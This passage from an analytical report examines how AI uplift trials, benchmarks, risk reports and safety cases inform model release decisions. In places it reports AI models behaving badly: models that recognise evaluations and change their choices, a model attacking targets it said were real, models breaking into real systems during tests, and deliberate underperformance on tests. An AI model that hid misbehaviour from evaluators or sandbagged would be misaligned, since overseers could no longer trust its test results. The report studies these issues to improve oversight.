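| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | 153 novices | Laboratory work with or without AI | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it completed the core tasks | Whether to relax biological safeguards on models of that generation |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Computer-based biology tasks with or without AI | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% | Whether to restrict help with those tasks |
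| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Written attack plans with or without AI | Uplift above the team's threshold for radiological weapons only | Whether to add safeguards before release, and for which weapons |
| *Beyond Automation* | 40 people in matched pairs | Penetration testing with or without AI | The AI working alone gained no foothold on any internal machine | Whether safeguards should focus on human users or on attacks by AI alone |

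The Amazon trial is most clearly connected to a decision because the team set its thresholds in advance. One group planned an attack using a search engine, and another used the AI model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised its plan with the model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which involved AI. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans.

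After the radiological result, Amazon added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filter. In a retest, the model fell below the thresholds. Other criteria in the same trial were less useful. One was whether at least 10% of the AI-assisted plans involved expert-level instruction. The figures ranged from 19% to 69% across the four types of weapon, so all four met the criterion and it could not show which one needed more safeguards.

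Requiring an improvement in both new and revised plans reduces false alarms but makes missing a real danger more likely. If each comparison were as accurate as the developer's one-month study and their errors were independent, acting only when both gave a warning would have a value of 3.70 in the worked example. Acting when either gave a warning would have a value of 10.86. The second rule is better here because a missed danger is five times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who weighed these errors differently might reasonably choose the stricter rule.

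The laboratory trial had a different problem, which was that far fewer participants completed the core tasks than the 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group its designers expected. Given the success rate without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If we treat these chances as detection rates, with 5% false alarms and the payoffs in the worked example, a rate of 36% would be worth nothing and a rate of 73% would be worth about 7.3. Whether the trial could have justified relaxing a safeguard therefore depends on how large an uplift has to be before it is dangerous.

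The trial still showed where to test next. The AI group got further than the internet group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. An evaluator could track that weakness with a benchmark and repeat the expensive trial only after scores improve substantially.

The computer-based trial's headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, appears to be a ratio of odds. The success rate rose from 5% to 17%, a factor of about 3.4, and a risk model that multiplies probabilities should use that factor instead. Novices with AI did no better on the long-form virology test, scoring 0.53 compared with 0.58 for those without it.

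The evidence on hacking is more limited. In *Beyond Automation*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed when working alone, but a stronger model might succeed. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice with an AI tool through five challenges and compared the results with those of 29 earlier contestants. A study of one person can show that something is possible, but not how much AI helps a typical attacker.

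Whole attacks are also hard to study because most of them fail. In the break-in example, AI raises the success rate of an attempt from 10% to 12.5%. A trial would need about 2,500 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. AI raises the chance of stealing a password from 25% to 37.5%, so a trial of that step alone would need only about 210 attempts per group.

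### What weakens a test

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. The developer's invented benchmark gives a false alarm 60% of the time. As models improve and the benchmark nears saturation, more models that would cause only a small loss pass it, which raises the false alarm rate. Once that rate exceeds about 79%, the benchmark has no value for this decision.

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours on a nearly saturated set of tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a developer had promised to add safeguards once the model's horizon reached 24 hours, this result could not have shown whether it had.

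METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best models would complete half of a new set of 32-hour tasks within a month, so an expensive benchmark may be useful for only a few model releases before it needs replacing.

The measured horizon also depends on how long people take to do the tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A measured horizon of 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Such an error matters for a fixed limit on the horizon, but much less for a forecast of how quickly models are improving.

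Tasks that require judgement are another gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Automatic scoring works poorly for such tasks, so measuring progress on them takes more expert time.

A test can also miss a capability because the people running it don't try hard enough to draw it out, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success. In the laboratory trial, everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. However, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. The researchers caution against treating their result as a worst case.

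Models that suspect they are being tested are harder to evaluate, because they may behave differently outside the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Asking a model whether it suspects a test isn't a reliable check. *Evaluation Awareness*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

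A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters to a decision only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect.

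It matters whether suspicion makes the model look better or worse. Suppose an alignment test has the same error rates and payoffs as the developer's one-month study when the model suspects nothing. If suspicion makes the model hide its bad behaviour in more than about 22% of the cases the test would have caught, the detection rate falls below 63% and the test becomes worthless. The 43% would be far above that limit if every affected choice hid bad behaviour, but some of those choices may have been harmless or made the model look worse.

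Bad behaviour remains informative even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the AISI incident and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

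A developer can check a test by first running it on a model known to be dangerous. Suppose the developer thinks its study is equally likely to have a detection rate of 80% or 50%. The average is 65%, which makes the study worth only 0.98. If the developer could learn the true rate before acting on the result, the study would be worth 3.64 on average, so the check would be worth up to 2.66.

### Do organisations measure the wrong things?

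Hubbard claims that the more attention a business gives to measuring a variable, the less the measurement tends to be worth. He calls this the "measurement inversion". By 1999 he had analysed about 20 large investments in information technology, each with 40 to 80 variables, and calculated the value of information for each variable. For most variables, it was zero. The variables with high information value were routinely ones that the client had never measured, while those that clients spent the most time on usually had little or none.

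In one case, a British insurer employed three or four people full-time to estimate the size of software projects. Hubbard compared their estimates with the results of more than 300 projects and found that, on average, they were no closer to the actual effort than the project managers' first guesses. He later reported the same pattern in 40 more projects, and INFORMS (2014), a professional society for operations research, reported a total of more than 80 analyses in many industries.

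The sample is large, but Hubbard's own firm analysed the cases, and clients who hire a consultant for a difficult decision may not be typical. Past measurement may also explain some of the pattern. A company that has tracked a quantity for years has little left to learn about it, even if the earlier measurements were useful.

A company could produce much of the pattern even by choosing which variables to measure at random. If only three of 60 variables matter and the company measures ten at random, all ten measurements will be worthless 57% of the time. The insurer's case is stronger evidence because Hubbard checked whether the measurements had improved the estimates.

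Some AI evaluations seem to fit Hubbard's claim. Laboratory trials don't measure how many more people would attempt an attack, although that accounted for nearly half of the added risk in Righetti's model. Measuring how often a model suspects a test, without measuring what it does as a result, is similar. The Amazon trial is a counterexample, since it took much effort and led to new safeguards before release. These few convenient examples can't show which pattern is more common.

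A fair test would use a set of past releases and the evaluations that developers paid for. For each release, an analyst would estimate how much learning each parameter was worth before the evaluations began, then compare that with the money and time spent measuring it. Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find the largest sources of uncertainty and where more evaluation would help most. These can differ, as the background crime example showed.

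## Checking published threat models and risk reports

Most readers of a threat model had no part in writing it, and many see it only after the company has made its choice. They can still check how much of it bears on that choice, but they need the options and the decision rule. If the document gives neither, readers have to supply both and say that they did, because a different list of options can change every answer.

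### Four questions about each detail

The reader takes each detail in turn and stops at the first "no":

1. Does the detail feed a parameter of the risk model?
2. Would a different value of that parameter change how the options compare?
3. Does the parameter's plausible range include a switching value?
4. Can someone learn the true value before the decision?

If all four answers are yes, research on that detail could change the choice. If only the last answer is no, the detail still matters, but the developer has to act on its best estimate or pick an option that it can reverse later. Other details may be worth keeping if they give a critic something to test, which supports the document's credibility, or if they point to a hazard that the risk model leaves out. The author could delete the rest.

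The table applies the questions to the developer that has five release options, launches in eight weeks, and wants the lowest expected total cost. Account monitoring is its best option at the central estimates. The ranges are invented.

| Detail in the threat model | Parameter | Plausible range | Where the best option changes | Known within eight weeks? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most groups send the AI model many requests | Share of break-ins by high-volume groups | 10% to 60% | 19% | Yes, from logs of the current model | Can change the choice |
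| Fifty groups will use the model | Number of groups | 30 to 120 | 16 and 75 | No, police figures take six months | Matters, but the developer must use its best estimate |
| Groups that reach the servers lock the files half of the time | Chance of success at that step | 30% to 70% | 16% and 75% | No need to ask | Can't change the choice by itself |
| The malicious software gets past three named antivirus programs | None of its own | n/a | n/a | n/a | Supports credibility |
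| One group bribed an employee | None yet | n/a | n/a | n/a | Reveals a hazard |
| The group launders its ransom through online casinos | None | n/a | n/a | n/a | Does neither |

When a detail reveals a hazard, the analyst should add it to the threat model and repeat the check. Suppose bribery is a third way into the network and works 10% of the time, with or without AI. Attempts succeed more often, but the AI model's uplift falls from 2.5 to 2.25 percentage points because groups get in more often without its help. Added losses fall from $100 million to $97.5 million, and monitoring is still the best option.

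Two readers doing this audit are most likely to disagree about the ranges. A reader who thinks there are between 30 and 70 groups would conclude that the number of groups can't change the choice, since that would take 75. Each reader should therefore write down the ranges before calculating any switching values, and note the page where each detail appears. Checking details one at a time can also miss combinations that change the choice. Seventy groups that lock the files 60% of the time would cause $168 million in added losses, which would make verified access the cheapest option, although neither figure would do so alone.

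The audit should also record the date of the version it covers. OpenAI (2026) lists two changes made to its GPT-6 Astra system card within four weeks of the model's release, one to the alignment evaluations and one that added an appendix on a new product.

### What earlier audits checked

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) carried out an early audit of studies on the misuse of open-weight models, from phishing to biological weapons. They checked whether each study identified the threat, described existing risks and defences, gave evidence of added risk, considered how easily people could defend against it, and stated its uncertainties and assumptions. Most of the studies left out at least one of these, and the team concluded that the research didn't show how much risk open models add to what people can already do with other technology.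 The models in those studies are now very old, but the questions about the baseline still apply. The framework doesn't cover whether an answer would change anyone's choice.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It is a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do with chemistry and biology. Under the standard, developers should explain how each test relates to a threat, how they built the test, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities and how people perform on the same tasks. They should also say which results would have led them to a different conclusion. With that information, a reader can answer the third question in the audit for a single test.

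*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate. Such a score measures how complete a framework is. A company could raise its score considerably without adding the one trigger that would change its next release, so the score can't replace checking whether the framework would change that decision.

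### Five documents compared

The next table applies a shorter version of the audit to whole documents. The entries are this report's own judgments, and another reader might reasonably dispute some of them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models up to July 15. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 came out with the model in November. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The table also includes SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small firms, the only one of its models for which Murray and colleagues asked human experts about AI's effect. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research.

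| | Anthropic's August risk report | Mythos 5.2 system card | OpenAI's overview of Astra | SaferAI's ransomware model | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Continued use of existing models | Release in two forms | Release with stronger protections | None | Whether to keep using a suspect AI or slow down |
| Baseline | Total risk, and risk added to that from other companies' models | Earlier Claude models, and experts without AI | Not needed for a capability threshold | Attackers with little or no AI | A Chinese rival's progress |
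| Attacker numbers | Not applicable to misalignment | Expert teams stand in for attackers | Not needed for a capability threshold | Yes, with ranges | Not applicable |
| Effect of mitigations | In words, such as "somewhat likely" | Different safeguards on each form | Describes the protections | None, since attackers have unrestricted access | One ending for each choice |
| Uncertainty | In words, with four listed limitations | In words | In words | Probability distributions | Separate forecasts |
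| Finding that would change the conclusion | For automated research, a twofold speed-up | Unclear for the next biology threshold | Reaching the "Critical" level | None, as there is no choice to change | Evidence about the AI's aims, and the size of the lead |
| Where to look | Pages 13 and 25 to 71 | Sections 2.2 to 2.4 | Opening summary | Executive summary and section 2 | October 2027 and the two endings |

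OpenAI's document has the clearest link between a finding and an action. A model reaches the Critical level if, with suitable tools, it can find new security flaws and develop attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without a human directing each step. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because it couldn't rule out these abilities. OpenAI then decided that Astra had reached the threshold. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring among the restrictions that followed. OpenAI also planned to give a group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities first, then extend it to more defenders. As with other capability thresholds, reaching the level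 doesn't show which of these measures would prevent the most attacks.

The system card for Mythos 5.2 gives many figures on biology, but it's hard to tell how close any of them came to changing the outcome. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams used the model to plan research. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Of the 16 participants working on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model.

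Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what higher number would have met the threshold. The figures clearly help estimate a parameter, but without a stated cutoff a reader can't tell whether 15 days is close to the limit or far from it. Anthropic could have specified in advance that, for example, two reports scoring at least 6 for feasibility would cross the threshold. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic partly answers the question by citing weaknesses that it considered enough to keep an earlier model below CB-2. A model without those weaknesses would presumably be closer to the threshold.

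Which test of a model is most useful can depend on its safeguards. As in June, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations have to apply for Mythos. Testing the model without safeguards helps decide who should get Mythos. For Fable, it is more useful to test how often people get past the safeguards.

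SaferAI's model gives numbers for the rows that companies tend to describe only in words. Murray and colleagues list deployment decisions by AI companies among its intended uses, but the model has no release options, so a developer would have to add its own options and costs. The experts' estimates of uplift also varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so they disagreed most about the most capable AI, which is the case a developer faces when releasing a new model.

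The story in *AI 2027* gives no probabilities, but it describes a decision more clearly than many technical documents do. In October 2027, a committee has suggestive evidence that the company's best AI is working against it, and a Chinese company is only about two months behind. The committee can keep using the AI or slow down, and the story follows both choices. Suppose slowing down would remove the danger from this AI but add 30 percentage points to the chance that the rival builds a dangerous one. If both outcomes are equally bad, the committee should slow down only if it thinks the chance that its own AI is dangerous is above 30%. A six-month lead might lower that threshold to 10%. The size of the lead therefore passes the first three questions. The names of the companies and most of the dates don't affect the choice.

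### When a company gives its ratings in words

Anthropic bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims. Two of them are that hidden, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across the board is "very unlikely", and that if it exists, the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing a catastrophe. Both terms need numbers before anyone can compare them with a switching value. A reader who takes them to mean 1% and 70% gets a 0.3% chance of misalignment that the company fails to contain, while one who takes them to mean 10% and 50% gets 5%, about 17 times as much. If the acceptable limit were 1%, these readers would disagree about whether to use the model, even though both accept Anthropic's claims.

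In August, Anthropic raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company said its arguments would probably still support "very low", but that it chose "low" because it was uncertain. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes that uncertainty to the incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. It released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 under the higher rating. Anthropic was candid about its doubt, but outsiders would learn more from the change if they knew which rating would have stopped a release.

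The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, on page 72. The review may catch mistakes, but it can't count as independent evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

A larger problem for the audit is that the report doesn't cover hacking, the risk behind Anthropic's most visible decisions this year. Worries about hacking determined who got access to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary for security specialists, finds no chapter, rating or threshold for offensive hacking in the report's 186 pages, although hacking explains many of the changes since February. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that hacking isn't catastrophic enough by itself, but thinks the company needs to deal with it in practice.

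The system cards do cover hacking, and they sometimes describe a trade-off. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms. To judge that choice, a reader would want to know how many attacks the wider margin stops and how much legitimate work it interrupts. Both quantities pass the second question, and the company can measure at least the interruptions from its own records.

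### What outside reviewers found missing

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research and development as very low. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

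Sample size matters a lot in a survey like this. If none of 15 randomly chosen employees thinks a model could do their job, up to 18% of all staff could still think so, at 95% confidence. If none of 150 thought so, the upper limit would be 2%. METR recommended a larger sample, finer response options and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. It also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

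METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In a separate review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) also drew on its own measurements and on non-public material from the company. A reader with only the published report could not have made either check.

By August, the disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report said the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly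 two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Mowshowitz gives METR's later estimate, for October, as about 1.9 times and potentially up to 3. As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 5% chance that the true speed-up is above 3, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. There would then be about a 43% chance that it is above the threshold of 2. So the parameter easily passes the third question in the audit, and a better measurement could well put it on the other side of the threshold. Whether that measurement is worth making depends on what Anthropic would do differently at 2.1 than at 1.9. Mowshowitz objects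 to Anthropic's decision not to treat the threshold as crossed when it released Mythos 5.2.

Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it has become less confident because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer capture improvements in its models. Running them again would therefore have almost no value for this decision, but directly measuring how quickly the company's research is progressing could have a lot.

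Outsiders may not be able to examine such a measurement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even another expert with full access might have reached a different estimate. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of a risk model. A regulator could then repeat the audit using evidence that the public can't see.

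How much a reader can learn from a review depends on its terms and timing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. If companies veto some critical reviews and readers never hear of them, the published ones will give too favourable a picture on average. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release and had recorded its observations by September 23, almost seven weeks before the launch, which was early enough to affect the release decision. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but it was uncertain.

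Some of the most useful details in a risk report can look like routine administration. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. Anthropic did not know this in February, and the discovery led it to revise its earlier conclusion about existing weapons.

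Which conversations a filter covers is a detail that passes all four questions. It affects the share of harm that the filter prevents, and a company can check it in its own logs within days. A filter that stops 95% of the harmful requests it checks will stop only 76% overall if a fifth of all harmful requests come from a source it doesn't cover. The number of unfiltered conversations is much less informative than its size suggests, because the risk depends on how many of the contractors might have wanted to build a weapon and whether any of those conversations gave them substantial help.

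### What narrative detail is good for

The audit judges details by their effect on a known choice, so it may undervalue scenarios written to discover what could go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) defends long, detailed scenarios as a way to make such discoveries. It argues that the main difficulty with advanced AI is that nobody can list all the events that need probabilities. Analysts also tend to infer future risks only from past ones. The paper therefore proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process.

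Their starting point is a standard insurance model. If catastrophes of some kind occur at an average rate of λ per year and each causes a random loss Z, the expected loss over t years is:

E[X(t)] = λ × t × E[Z]

An analyst who uses only past events implicitly sets the rate λ to zero for anything that has not happened yet. Writing a scenario for a previously unimagined event lets someone estimate its rate and the damage it would cause.

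Suppose the developer reads a scenario and becomes convinced that criminals could use its model to build a destructive worm. Such a worm would cause $8 billion in damage. If the underwriters put the chance at 0.5% a year, the worm adds $40 million to the expected losses of $100 million. Assuming that each safeguard stops the same share of worms as of break-ins, monitoring remains the best option. At 1% a year, the expected losses total $180 million and verified access becomes the cheapest option. The best option changes at 0.625%, so the probability of a worm is worth researching, even though the scenario contained no numbers.

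Carpenter and colleagues take their main example from a US programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. The scenario places a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. Most of these details affect the loss estimates. The address and the wind determine which insured buildings the contamination reaches, and the time of day affects how many people are at work. With a vaguer scenario, each insurer would have imagined a different attack, so nobody could have added up their estimates.

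The case for this process rests mostly on a mathematical model. In that model, the process does better than using past events alone, given certain assumptions about the costs of writing and assessing scenarios. The model doesn't show that real underwriters can estimate the chance of an unprecedented AI catastrophe.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) tests a more modest use of scenarios. Its system compares a new AI product with 2,034 past incidents, picks the most relevant ones and writes scenarios of how the product could fail in similar ways. Twenty-one people familiar with AI tried it. Their diagrams and spoken explanations suggested that they considered a wider range of risks and used incidents more often to justify their judgements.

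The feedback helps show which details people miss. The original system compared products and incidents on eight features, including the type of technology, the setting and the users. After the study, Tang and colleagues added 13 more, including existing safeguards and the feasibility of a mitigation, which both matter directly when choosing between mitigations. The system's choice of incidents also beat a generic alternative in 86.2% of comparisons, but the judge was a language model, and an AI model had also supplied the system's training ratings. The result measures how relevant the incidents seemed, not whether anyone made a better decision.

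The main danger of a detailed story is that it can seem more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, even though a suspension after an invasion is only one way for a suspension to happen.

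Scenarios can still include detail, because a story can legitimately raise an estimate. A forecaster who reads about the bribed employee may realise they had overlooked some of the ways criminals can get into a network, and should then raise their estimate for break-ins of any kind. The mistake is to rate a break-in involving a bribe as more likely than a break-in of any kind. Carpenter and colleagues' separation of writers from underwriters may help, because people who have spent weeks on a story are probably poor judges of its likelihood. But underwriters who read the same vivid text can make the same mistake.

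An analyst can easily test whether detail makes a scenario seem more likely than it is. One group of experts estimates the chance of an event described in a single sentence, and another estimates the chance of a full scenario describing one way that event could happen. If the second group's estimate is higher, the analyst should leave it out of the risk model. The scenario can still help people look for missing hazards, but experts who supply probabilities should start with the general event and then consider the specific scenario.

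## Checking whether a safety case supports its decision

Unlike a threat model, which can leave its conclusion open, a safety case has to defend one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the format to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. A reviewer has to judge both whether the argument is sound and whether it supports the decision that someone wants to base on it.

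### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings. An argument connects a claim to narrower claims, or to evidence such as a test result. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail.

Suppose the developer in the worked example must keep added losses from cybercrime below $50 million a year, and wants to release its model with better refusals and account monitoring. A very small safety case might contain these parts:

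| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | With these safeguards, the model adds less than $50 million a year in losses |
| Subclaim | Without safeguards, it would add no more than $100 million |
| Evidence | The developer's risk model |
| Subclaim | The safeguards stop more than half of those losses |
| Evidence | A red-team test |
| Argument | If both subclaims are true, less than $50 million remains |
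| Assumption | The $100 million includes every important way criminals could use the model |

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types of defeater. (The lead author is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett who proposed the formula for global catastrophes.) A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a criminal group selling a jailbreak that beats both safeguards. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the red-teamers owning shares in the company. An undercutting defeater is a reason that even sound evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, the red team may have imitated only high-volume groups, when careful groups cause most of the break-ins. Hiring independent red-teamers would remove the conflict of interest, but it wouldn't make the tests cover careful groups.

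Evidence supports a claim only as much as it raises confidence in that claim. If the developer was already 90% sure that the safeguards work and a successful test raises this to 91%, the test has contributed very little, even though the claim now looks well supported.

### How doubt accumulates

Suppose a safety case has ten subclaims that must all be true, and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, its confidence in the whole case is:

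0.95¹⁰ = 0.599, or about 60%

Being 95% confident in the whole case would require being about 99.5% confident in every subclaim. Barrett and colleagues worked through part of a cyber safety case, the claim that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. That claim rests on seven components, and reaching 95% confidence overall would require 99.3% confidence in each. Their illustrative estimates for the components ranged from 60% to 90%, which gave an overall confidence of 17%.

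Whether 60% confidence is enough depends on the other options. Suppose releasing the model with monitoring costs $55 million in total if the safety case is right, and $115 million if any subclaim is false, because the safeguards would then stop nothing. Restricting access to verified customers costs $70 million either way. Monitoring is the better choice only if the developer is more than 75% confident in its case. At 60%, the expected cost of monitoring is $79 million.

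But multiplication can give the wrong confidence. If all ten subclaims depend on the same red team, they may be true or false together, and confidence in the whole case could be as high as 95%. If no two of them could be false at the same time, the doubts add up and confidence falls to 50%. This second calculation, the "sum of doubts", gives a valid lower limit however the subclaims are related, although Barrett and colleagues describe it as assuming independence. The developer's choice changes at 75%, which is between these two figures, so the reviewer needs to find out what the subclaims have in common.

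Multiplying is also wrong when either of two arguments would be enough. Two independent arguments that each deserve 80% confidence give 96% together. Multiplying also lowers the overall confidence with each subclaim added for thoroughness, so a developer could make its case look stronger by leaving out an awkward one.

A false subclaim doesn't always lead to disaster either. Taking a model offline in eight days instead of seven might do little extra harm. If a failure in the worked example let losses rise to only $70 million, the total with monitoring would be $85 million, and the developer would need only 50% confidence to choose monitoring.

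A safety case can also put the uncertainty into the claim. Murray and colleagues think their simulations can support confident claims of the form "there is an X% chance that annual damage exceeds Y". This avoids treating each subclaim as either true or false, but the developer still has to check whether the simulation leaves out an important route to harm.

Safety engineers are sceptical of such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative confidence methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Even Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues use, recommend its results only for comparisons, such as finding the weakest part of a case.

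### The argument that a model lacks a capability

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two types of safety case for misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model can't give dangerous help even without safeguards. If the model can, the developer needs a control case, which is an argument that the safeguards prevent misuse.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an inability case for hacking. It starts by dividing cyberattacks into known and new types. For the known types, the developer takes four steps:

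1. Choose the easiest ways in which AI could enable harm. One example is helping a non-expert to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice would.
2. Choose test tasks that stand in for the attack, mainly "capture the flag" puzzles in which the solver has to find text hidden in a computer system.
3. Set a score that counts as dangerous, ideally by testing how well people at each skill level do without AI.
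4. Test the model and show that the evaluators tried hard enough to draw out its abilities.

Nobody can write such tests for attacks that don't exist yet, so the developer promises to watch for new attacks, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary.

The choice to release depends mostly on the gap between the model's score and the dangerous score. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of the puzzles and the model solves 25%. Better prompts and tools would have to raise the model's score by 60% to reach the dangerous score. If they could plausibly raise it by only 30%, to 32.5%, the case for release still holds. But if the study of apprentices was poor and they really solve only 30%, a model that scores 32.5% is too capable. The choice also depends on whether success at the puzzles predicts success in real attacks, and on whether the developer could withdraw the model quickly,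 which is impossible if its weights are open.

Other parts of the template could not reverse the decision. Every attack is either known or new by definition. Scenarios with more sophisticated attackers add little once the model has failed the easiest scenarios, provided that difficulty for people is a good guide to difficulty for AI. A second check of the scoring matters less when the score is far below the limit.

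Goemans and colleagues also assume, without evidence, that they have identified every important reason why a test might underestimate a model. They list only two, lack of effort by the evaluators and deliberate underperformance by the model, and the whole case could fail if they missed a third.

The template covers whether AI makes attackers more skilled, but not whether it lets them attack more often, which Goemans and colleagues leave for future research. In the worked example, the extra attempts alone cause $30 million in losses. An inability case could therefore be correct about skill and still support a release that exceeds a $20 million limit on losses.

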